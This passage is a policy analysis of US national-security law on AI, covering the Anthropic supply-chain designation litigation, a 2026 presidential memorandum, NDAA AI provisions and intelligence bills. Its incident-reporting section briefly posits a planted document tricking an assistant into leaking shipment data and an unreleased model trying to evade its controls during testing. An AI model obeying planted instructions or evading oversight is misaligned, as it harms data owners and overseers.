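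The majority relied partly on two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

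Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the CDC problem, and the CDC was not using the model made for national-security customers. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the overseas operation.

On the First Amendment claim, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. It also held that the department had failed to follow FASCSA's procedures for hearing from a company before excluding it, but that the error was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

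Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, which she distinguished from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

The majority and the dissent mainly disagree about the words "otherwise manipulate". Read alone, "manipulate" can describe any deliberate change, but it ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests something hostile. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose. Henderson's narrower reading seems better, because every developer shapes its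 model through training. If that counts as manipulation, the statute could cover nearly any model that refuses a request. The majority's strongest support is the phrase "any person", which Congress used in place of section 3252's "an adversary". The majority also resolved ambiguity in the government's favor because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

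The two rulings do not formally conflict because they interpret different statutes. In practice, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of defense contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove it when a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

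### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and the law are responsible for governing the armed forces, and that a commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, that requirement would be a serious defect in a weapon system. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

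Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. It argues that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and that the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. If the department can do without Anthropic, it has a strong case for ending the contract but a weak one for a supply-chain designation, because it can avoid the risk by not using Claude in weapons.

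Ending the contract would not stop Claude from reaching a military system through another contractor's product, possibly without the Pentagon knowing about the limits on Claude's use. The designation addresses that risk, but so could a narrower rule, such as requiring contractors to disclose which models they use and on what terms.

A "lawful use" term also protects people only as far as the law does. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) criticizes Congress for failing to pass privacy protections, which leaves limits on mass surveillance to closed negotiations between the military and a company. EFF, a digital-rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its criticism applies to Anthropic's contract too. A private contract is a poor way to limit government surveillance, because the next vendor can agree to different terms.

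### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position on vendor limits a rule for national-security agencies generally. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and it replaced a Biden memorandum centered on civil rights and privacy. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that agencies must end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools, and that many readers took this provision to be aimed at Anthropic.

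The memorandum binds the agencies. A developer that sells nothing to them has no obligation under it, and a vendor that refuses a lawful use loses the contract but breaks no law. The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal is not enough to lose the contract. It is less clear whether a standing limit in a contract counts as repeated refusal, or whether a refusal built into a model counts each time a user encounters it.

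Ending a contract is also the remedy Lin left open to the government, so the memorandum may be more durable than the designations if agencies do not use it to punish a vendor for its opinions. The memorandum also raises the cost of any safety limit a developer might want to apply to all customers. For example, a company that trains its models to refuse certain biological questions might have to make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

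The government has not applied the policy consistently. The National Security Agency reportedly kept access to Mythos under a limited waiver, according to Lau and colleagues. An agency that badly needs a model has a reason to tolerate the vendor's terms, so the most capable developers have the most room to keep their limits.

### Buying power for and against safety limits

A developer can escape a contract condition by giving up its government work, but that can cost far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that reinstating all the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against the estimate. Much of the pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its other customers, which Lin held unlawful. The remaining exclusion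 covers only defense work, so the lawful pressure is smaller.

This pressure can also work against safety. The Pentagon could require a contractor to protect its model weights under section 1513 and, in the same contract, to give up its limits on use. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions for GenAI.mil before it refused the last two demands. The CDC incident is more troubling for frontier safety than the argument over weapons, because the D.C. Circuit accepted a commercial model's refusals as evidence of a supply-chain risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government may now be able to use the statute against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

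Seventeen former national-security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, made a similar argument to the court in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they said developers cannot promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They did not show that any developer had dropped a safeguard for this reason. Anthropic kept its two limits, although doing so harmed it considerably.

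Defenders of contract conditions can reasonably reply that the Pentagon's demand came from a secretary's memo, whereas section 889 is a statute, which a secretary cannot simply reverse. Congress could likewise require AI vendors to run particular safety tests, or bar the Pentagon from penalizing a vendor for keeping a published safeguard. Section 1513 does neither, and it leaves the content of its requirements to the department, which is therefore free to write weak ones.

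### Vendor clauses in the fiscal 2027 bills

The fiscal 2027 bills contain some contract terms for AI companies. Section 1637 would keep contractors from training commercial models on government data and would require purchasing rules that protect the data from unauthorized disclosure. It would restrict what a vendor does with its commercial models, but its purpose is to protect the government's information.

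Other acquisition provisions in the bills would make conditions easier to meet or less common. Field lists section 1626, which would set up grants for small businesses and new suppliers seeking cybersecurity certification. Section 803 would limit which purchasing clauses apply to commercial products. Because the Pentagon buys much of its AI commercially, section 803 could reduce the standard conditions AI vendors face, depending on which clauses it removes.

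None of the acquisition provisions that Field lists would decide whether the Pentagon may demand "all lawful uses" or exclude a vendor that refuses. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for the final act to hold the department to safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops AI for military use. Such rules would limit the Pentagon as a user of AI but would do little to regulate developers' own conduct.

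## Studies, briefings and pilot programs in the defense bills

Contract terms like those in the Anthropic dispute are a small part of what Congress writes about AI in the defense bills. Most AI sections direct the Pentagon or another agency to do something, such as set up a committee or a pilot program. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has been in the annual defense bill. Much of the federal law on AI therefore places no obligation on developers.

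### A tally of the fiscal 2026 act

Published counts of the act's AI sections differ because there is no agreed standard for how much a section must say about AI to be counted. ETO, the Georgetown University group that runs the AGORA database, counts 37. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), written for government contractors, lists 20 and puts the total at nearly triple the previous year's. Eight more appear in AGORA, in the analysis by Basumallik and colleagues, and in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The table sorts these 28 by their strictest effect on a company.

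| Type | Number | Provisions, with section numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct duty | 1 | Limits on American investment in Chinese technology companies |
| Contract condition | 3 | Security requirements for AI contractors (1513); ban on DeepSeek and similar AI (1532); ban on intelligence contracts with Chinese military companies in biotechnology (6703) |
| Directive: committees and task forces | 4 | Small drones (914); model assessment (1533); AI test environments (1534); advanced AI (1535) |
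| Directive: research, trials and new uses | 8 | Research institutes (224); biological data (245); logistics (347); vehicle maintenance (350); Navy training (547); financial audits (1007); joint research with Israel and other partners (1234); data and AI at diplomatic posts (5301) |
| Directive: policies and guidance | 8 | Technology transfer (1086); AI security (1512); staff training (1515); data centers on bases (1531); intelligence agencies' use and protection of AI (6601 to 6604) |
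| Directive: reports and intelligence work | 4 | Autonomous-weapons waivers (1061); AI spending in Cyber Command's budget reviews (1542); China's biotechnology (6616, 6708) |

Directives make up 24 of the 28 AI-related sections. ETO's higher figure implies about nine more, but directives would still be nearly two-thirds of the total even if none of the nine were directives.

Several sections were hard to classify. Section 1532 orders the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and certain other companies from its systems, and bars contractors from using that AI in their Pentagon contracts. It counts as a contract condition because of the ban on contractors. Section 1513 binds no one until the Pentagon writes a purchasing regulation, which Congress ordered it to do. Section 6703 determines who may sell to the intelligence agencies but sets no terms for those who do. A stricter count would treat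 1513 and 6703 as directives, leaving 1532 as the only contract condition.

Two of the directives could also affect companies later. Section 245 requires the Pentagon to set storage rules for biological data from research it funds, and laboratories might have to follow them as a condition of funding. Section 6602 directs intelligence officials to draft model contract terms on data rights, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Those terms would bind a vendor only once an agency put them in the vendor's contract.

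The only direct duty in the 28 provisions applies to investors. A developer that trains a powerful model, sells it only to private American customers and makes no restricted investment abroad has no obligation under any of them.

### The steering committee on advanced AI

Section 1535 concerns the most capable AI systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), a Senate bill that went to the Armed Services Committee, had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee." The enacted version keeps the bill's April 1, 2026 deadline for setting up the committee but gives it a less specific name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the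 provision when negotiators released the compromise text that December.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers", which might bring in people from companies or universities, but Congress reserved no seats for them.

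The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the committee a long list of work:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that now exist;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, including frontier models, software agents and new kinds of chips;
- assess how adversaries might use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against it;
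- analyze what advanced AI would do to the Pentagon's networks and to commanders' control of operations;
- develop a strategy with ethical and technical limits, including ways for people to override an AI system.

Congress did not define AGI in the section, so the members must agree on a definition before forecasting when it might arrive. Much of what they need to know about future models is in companies' unpublished plans and test results. They have no power to demand information from developers, so they will have to rely on what companies choose to share or what other agencies already hold.

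The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

In early December 2026, the report's deadline was still some weeks away. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. They point out that Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the lack of public evidence proves little. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

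Basumallik and colleagues see reasons to doubt the committee's design. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy officials may delegate the work to subordinates, who could produce a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the harder disagreements for later. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. The 11 months between the report and the committee's end could be the most useful period, if members of Congress keep asking what the Pentagon is doing with the findings.

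### How the Pentagon must assess its own models

Section 1533 puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of a team drawn from the military services, the combatant commands and the purchasing offices. The team must write a single method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and guidelines for models it is considering. According to the full text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the method must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security, compliance with ethical principles and documentation of how a model was developed. It must also let the Pentagon rely on assessments by other agencies, which could include CAISI's tests.

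| Deadline | What the Pentagon must finish |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name offices to lead on particular uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Complete the assessment method |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all "major" AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team and continue its duties in another office |

The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. This lets Congress follow progress more closely than it can follow the steering committee's, since the committee has to submit only one report.

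A major system must have at least 500 Pentagon users a year, support military operations or a Pentagon function such as personnel management, and be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A commercial chatbot that 40,000 employees use and that can read personnel records would probably qualify. Officials would test it, record the results and brief Congress.

The law sets no passing score and does not require the Pentagon to withdraw a system that does badly. The team must create a process for approving uses of AI, so officials could refuse a use because of a poor assessment. The vendor would then lose some Pentagon business but could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

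The documentation requirement is the most likely to lead to an obligation on developers. The Pentagon usually does not know how a vendor trained its model, so officials who want training records will have to ask the vendor for them. A vendor could refuse unless its contract required it to answer, but the Pentagon could add such a term without another act of Congress.

The schedule may be too slow. Basumallik and colleagues note that developers release new frontier models many times a year, while the assessments are not due until two years after the act became law. Congress also left "governance structures" and "use case-based risk" undefined, so it will be hard to tell whether the team has done its job well, though Congress could argue that experts should set these standards. ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped the provision survive the final negotiation, expects the assessments to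 set "crucial precedents" (*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*).

### The fiscal 2027 proposals

The House and Senate committee drafts of the fiscal 2027 bill repeat the pattern of 2026. Basumallik and colleagues describe proposals on:

- reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon;
- wider use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision;
- competition among AI suppliers;
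- adversaries' AI capabilities;
- autonomous weapons.

The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft also included an "AI Model Rapid Deployment Framework". Judging by their subjects, all six provisions look like directives, although a rule on competition could change how companies bid. The seventh, the proposed limit on training commercial models with government data, would be a contract condition. None of the seven would put a direct duty on developers. The chip-sale restrictions that negotiators were considering in December came from other committees.

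The deployment framework could conflict with section 1533. The framework's name suggests that it shares the aim of Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies, which gave officials 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures to bring in the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October 2026, eight months before section 1533's assessment method is due. If Congress adds another fast process without linking it to section 1533, the Pentagon may choose and install many models before it has an agreed way to assess them.

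Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, offered an amendment to the House bill that has the same limits. It would order a review of "catastrophic and other significant risks" from advanced AI, but only those arising from the Pentagon's own purchase, development and use of such systems. The review would not cover what could happen if a company released a dangerous model to the public.

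### Whose incidents the House program covers

The House program would cover incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems that the Pentagon develops, buys or uses. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or behaves in a way its operators did not intend. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, even if nobody has yet.

Suppose a supply unit uses an assistant built on a commercial model, and a document with hidden instructions tricks the assistant into revealing shipment data. That would be an incident for the program. If the developer had found the same weakness in its consumer version a month earlier, it would have had no duty to report it. The developer also would not have to report that an unreleased model had tried to evade its controls during a test, because the Pentagon was neither developing nor using that model. Early warnings about frontier models may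 often come from such tests, since developers usually test a model's abilities before selling it.

The limit comes from committee jurisdiction. The Armed Services Committees can have the secretary order military units and offices to report, but requiring every laboratory to disclose its own incidents would need the consent of the House and Senate commerce committees. Sponsors of such a requirement would also have to choose an agency to receive the reports, set penalties for not reporting and decide how to protect trade secrets, none of which is necessary for the Pentagon program.

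As a middle course, the Armed Services Committees could require vendors to report incidents in the products they sell to the Pentagon. Section 1513 moves in that direction by requiring a security framework that covers incident reporting and extends to model weights, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). A vendor that uses the same weights in its government and consumer products might have to report a theft that affects both. That would depend on how the Pentagon writes the rule, and a developer with no Pentagon contract would still not have to report incidents.

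The House program could also help people outside the military. If Pentagon staff find a flaw in a commercial model and tell the developer, the developer can fix it for all its customers. But officials may hesitate to report a flaw they could use to attack an adversary's systems.

### Why directives dominate

A directive to the Pentagon needs no waiver from another committee and is at little risk from a germaneness objection. The Senate sent the Rounds bill to Armed Services alone, and the bill's main idea became law within five months. GovWin IQ found that nearly all the AI provisions in the House and Senate drafts survived into the fiscal 2026 act. The exceptions included a Senate plan for an AI system to detect missile threats and a House plan for up to 12 projects using generative AI. Outbound-investment limits, by contrast, took more than two years and a change of committee chairman to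 become law.

Directives also place little burden on the industry. Some create customers, and AI companies have no reason to lobby against those. Section 347 requires the Pentagon to try commercial AI in two logistics exercises in 2026. Section 350 gave the Army, Navy and Air Force 90 days to start pilot programs that use commercial AI to maintain vehicles. Section 1534 orders a task force to spread AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where employees can experiment without affecting live systems.

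The tally may be weaker evidence of Congress's attitude to AI than it seems. Defense bills consist largely of instructions to the Pentagon on every subject. The Congressional Research Service describes nine of the act's sections on cyber operations, all of which direct Pentagon officials or restrict the department's funds, and none of which places a duty on companies. Members who want to address AI in this bill naturally write in the same form. Other kinds of bills might contain a different mix, but few with AI provisions have become law.

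### Whether studies lead to binding rules

Supporters of directives often argue that they lead to rules by building expertise and giving Congress evidence, and the record since 2018 partly supports this. A directive has led to an obligation on companies when Congress wrote the next step into the statute. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors came about this way, although it took nearly six years. The AI security framework under section 1513 may arrive sooner because it is to become part of that existing program and the purchasing regulations, as Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains.

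The policy on autonomous weapons is the best example of a rule that has developed through repeated reporting requirements. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use, but allows waivers for urgent military need. In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress asked for a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The next year it required annual reports, through 2029, on the weapons approved and deployed. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act added a requirement for written notice within 30 days of each waiver, including the reasons and expected duration.

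For fiscal 2027, both chambers' committee drafts go beyond requiring reports. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify which commander authorizes, supervises and can stop the use of force. The Senate draft prescribes the policy in much greater detail and sets minimum standards. Basumallik and colleagues treat the sequence as a prime example of Congress building on earlier requirements. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic also made the subject more prominent in 2026, so the reports may not be the only reason for the new provisions. If the Senate version becomes law, its standards will bind the Pentagon, and companies will have to meet them only in weapons they build for the military.

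Other directives have only led to more directives. Congress ordered a roadmap for high-performance computing in the fiscal 2025 act, and section 1531 of the next act amended that order to have the Pentagon consider the energy needs of data centers on its bases. The Commerce Department's mandatory search for emerging technologies after 2018 also produced little.

Congress has also imposed restrictions without a study of this kind. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI and required no assessment first. The act's only direct duty, on outbound investment, built on the Treasury's existing program. In both cases lawmakers had already agreed on a foreign threat and could act without waiting for evidence from a new committee.

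A study may still help persuade lawmakers who have not reached such agreement, but the 2026 reports go to the defense committees, which are the wrong ones for a general rule on developers. The steering committee and the assessment team both report to them, and the Pentagon must send them a review of its AI security. Section 1512 required that review by August 31, 2026, and the review must identify any new legislation the department needs for its security policy, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Congress did not order the Pentagon to send any of this work to Senate Commerce or House Energy and Commerce. Members of those two committees will be able to read the unclassified part of the steering committee's report, which must be published, but the Pentagon does not have to publish the assessment briefings or the security review.

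## Intelligence bills and the NSA's AI Security Center

The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the 18 US intelligence agencies and write the annual Intelligence Authorization Act, which authorizes the agencies' spending. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program alone, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committees have no general authority over American companies. Their main link to the security of frontier models is the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

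Most of the spending details are in a classified schedule that has the force of law. According to the House committee's summary, its fiscal 2027 bill would "significantly" increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that the public text gives no further details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies would spend or on what terms.

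### The case for using the intelligence bill

Advocates can first point to information that only the government has. A developer may notice a strange login on its network, but it usually cannot know that a foreign spy service has ordered the theft of its model weights. The NSA might know this, and it also knows how foreign hackers usually work. The Senate Intelligence Committee has "repeatedly heard" that the government does too little to engage leading AI companies on counterintelligence, the work of protecting secrets from foreign spies.

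The executive branch has the same concern. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies also directed those agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that run them.

The second attraction is that Congress tends to pass the bill inside the defense act, as it did for fiscal 2025 and 2026. According to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, lobbied on AI in the fiscal 2027 bill, and several technology companies and defense contractors lobbied on other parts of it.

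A provision in the committees' own bill may still be dropped before enactment. The House committee's fiscal 2026 bill included major changes to the use of publicly available intelligence, but they did not make it into the final act.

### How the AI Security Center became law

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. He created it through an internal reorganization, which a later director could have reversed. In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. Their bill would have established the center in statute and given it a research test-bed, where outside researchers could examine companies' models in a secure facility with the companies' consent. It also proposed a public database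 to which companies could voluntarily report AI security and safety incidents.

Congress enacted a narrower version of the center in December 2024, as section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 intelligence act. The center was to develop guidance on countering techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information from them, and to promote the secure use of AI in national-security systems. Its functions did not include the test-bed, and developers did not have to follow its guidance.

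The fiscal 2026 act addressed theft more directly. Section 6601 requires the NSA to issue and update guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government. This guidance is also voluntary for developers, but the Pentagon could make parts of it binding on its suppliers by copying them into the security framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 of the same year's defense act.

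Section 6604 of the fiscal 2026 act requires agencies to remove certain foreign applications from national-security systems. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would extend that requirement to products from any Chinese company on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List. The change would reduce those companies' sales somewhat but place no duty on American developers.

In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved its own fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 9624, in a closed markup. The committee said the bill would "codify and expand" the center and strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats and safety. It is unclear what codifying would add to section 6504, unless the aim is to make the center harder to abolish.

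That could matter, because the NSA is reorganizing. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA planned five new mission centers, one of them for AI, starting in October 2026. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of full operation. The agency has not publicly explained how the AI Security Center will fit into the new structure.

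### The AI provisions of the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615) by 14 to 3 on May 20, 2026. According to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*, Warner, by then the committee's vice chairman, said the bill's AI provisions support and oversee the agencies' own use of the technology. That is accurate for most of its 11 AI sections.

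| Section | What the agencies would do | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | Share threat intelligence with AI companies in a three-year pilot program | Nothing, unless it joins and accepts the secrecy rules |
| 702, 705, 706 | Review, report on and label their own uses of AI, including in choosing targets for lethal strikes | Nothing |
| 703 | Write policy on AI agents and track security incidents in their own AI systems | Nothing directly, though agencies may want documents about its models |
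| 704 | Open a test-bed for AI security research | Nothing; it may choose to provide a model |
| 707, 708 | Study how AI could escalate a conflict and how hostile AI systems might attack theirs | Nothing |
| 709 | Assess the risks of AI exports and international AI agreements | File nothing new, but perhaps wait longer for an export license |
| 710 | Check whether the government's process for handling software flaws suits flaws in AI | Nothing |
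| 711 | Remove models that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images | Fix the model or lose the agencies' business |

Section 711 would effectively be a contract condition, and it is the only one of the 11 provisions under which a model's behavior decides whether a developer can sell it. It would ban a model from national-security systems if an agency head confirmed that the model failed a federal standard on abusive content, or if a federal court found that it had generated abusive images. Agencies and their contractors would then have 180 days to remove the model, unless they could add adequate safeguards or the agency head granted a waiver. The agency could also give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

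Congress could use the same form for a frontier safety rule, such as a ban on models that give substantial help with biological weapons. Like the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, such a rule would apply only to systems used for government work.

### Threat warnings and the test-bed

The pilot program in section 701 would let the AI Security Center share intelligence with companies in a form they can use. For example, if the NSA learned that a foreign service had planted malicious code in a software library that developers use for training, the center could remove the details that would expose its source and give the technical signs of the intrusion to company employees with security clearances. The company could then search its systems for those signs. It could use the information only against malicious foreign activity and could not pass it to outsiders without permission.

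The committee's report describes the partners as "frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers", but the bill covers only those that provide AI models or infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. A developer that sold only to consumers would get no warnings through the program, even if foreign spies were trying to steal its weights. A company could also lose access if the government stopped buying from it, although the bill forbids the NSA from excluding an eligible company for its political views.

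The committee used its report to try to cover other developers. It directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies and academic researchers, whether or not they work for the government, and for asking them to share information voluntarily. It also favored faster security clearances for leading AI companies. Because these instructions are report language, they lack the force of law.

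Section 704 would revive the test-bed from the Warner–Tillis bill. Private and academic researchers could study AI security there at a subsidized price, and could test a company's models before release if the company consented. The NSA would use the results to advise companies about attacks on their models and about foreign use of the models for hacking, weapons development or surveillance. Researchers could publish their findings unless withholding them was necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

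The drafting shows the section's age. It tells the NSA to rely on resources provided under Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110.

### Intelligence assessments before AI exports

Section 709 could affect developers more than any other part of the Senate's AI title. The Director of National Intelligence would have to give the president and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted an export license for AI technology. The director would have to do the same before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The technology covered includes American model weights, advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

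Each assessment would have to consider ten subjects, among them:

- the recipient country's own export controls;
- its dealings with China and Russia, and any past transfers of AI technology to them;
- what the United States would lose if the technology were passed on;
- the likely uses, including military and surveillance uses.

The committee reasoned that one mistaken export could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years, and said it knew of no formal way to get a full assessment to the president and Congress in time. That is a reasonable argument for assessing large chip sales or transfers of frontier model weights. But the bill sets no minimum value and makes no exception for allies, so a single chip-making machine bound for Japan would need the same assessment if it required a license. A joint model-testing agreement with a friendly government might need one too.

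The assessment would not bind Commerce, which could approve an export that the agencies considered dangerous. The bill makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for the 90-day wait and does not forbid Commerce to issue a license before it ends, so the length of any delay would depend on how the two cooperated. This drafting lets the intelligence committees influence export decisions without rewriting licensing rules that other committees oversee.

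Section 709 would probably not have changed the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because Commerce never granted a license in that case. The definition lists model weights but not access to a model on the developer's own servers, so the dispute over hosted models would remain.

### Why cooperation is voluntary

The pilot program and the test-bed would both be voluntary for companies. The bill bars the pilot program from setting "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI, and states that taking part does not count as regulatory approval. The committee found that the bill as a whole would have "no substantial regulatory impact".

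Committee jurisdiction explains much of this but not all, because the Senate bill does set general rules for private companies and individuals on subjects that belong to other committees. Section 807 would amend the Export Control Reform Act to prohibit payments for national-security licenses, and section 811 would make it a crime to send trade secrets abroad without authorization. The bill has no comparable rules for AI safety.

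Members of both parties also want to keep the intelligence agencies out of domestic regulation. Section 609 of the bill would limit the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and section 308 would state that the Director of National Intelligence has no police or subpoena powers. Five Republicans, led by the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, wrote that purely domestic work belongs to law enforcement. A duty to inspect American companies' models would be hard to reconcile with that position.

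Voluntary cooperation also has a practical advantage, because the center needs companies to describe their own weaknesses, and they may be more candid with an adviser than with an inspector. Section 701 would help by exempting what they share from public-records laws and preserving its trade-secret protection. But a developer with something to hide can decline to take part, and the bill has no provision for informing the public when a developer declines.

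### Objections to the NSA as a safety tester

The NSA helps to protect American systems but also exploits software flaws to spy on foreign targets, and these two jobs can conflict. The government has an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. If a test revealed a new way past a model's safeguards, the NSA might have a reason to keep it secret. Section 710 would have the NSA's director judge whether the procedure works for AI flaws, which the section defines to include ways around a model's safety mechanisms. The director would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, but no civilian agency that regulates or tests AI.

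Secrecy is a second problem. Democratic Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico voted against the Senate bill because, they wrote, the markup had not allowed necessary debate on certain classified activities. Wyden added that the majority had refused to consider his two amendments to the classified annex. They were not writing about the AI Security Center, but the same committee would oversee any testing there, and outsiders could do little to check the results.

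Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat who supported the bill, warned more generally against giving intelligence staff work that "may be better suited" to other departments. That concern applies to model testing because CAISI, a civilian body, already does it. A developer with many foreign customers may also prefer a civilian tester, because those customers could associate the NSA with surveillance.

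Supporters can answer that some tests depend on secret information. Testing whether a model would help a foreign military hack a particular system, for example, requires knowing what that military can already do. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a role in classified benchmarks for this kind of reason. The objections are strong against making the NSA the only judge of whether a model is safe, but weaker against having it warn companies about foreign spies, because no civilian agency has comparable information about them.

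## Proposals for national-security testing of frontier models

The NSA's AI Security Center can examine a commercial model only with the developer's consent. Two Senate bills, introduced in December 2024 and September 2025, would have made government testing mandatory for every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither had moved beyond referral to committee by mid-2026. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary testing instead.

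### Two Senate bills

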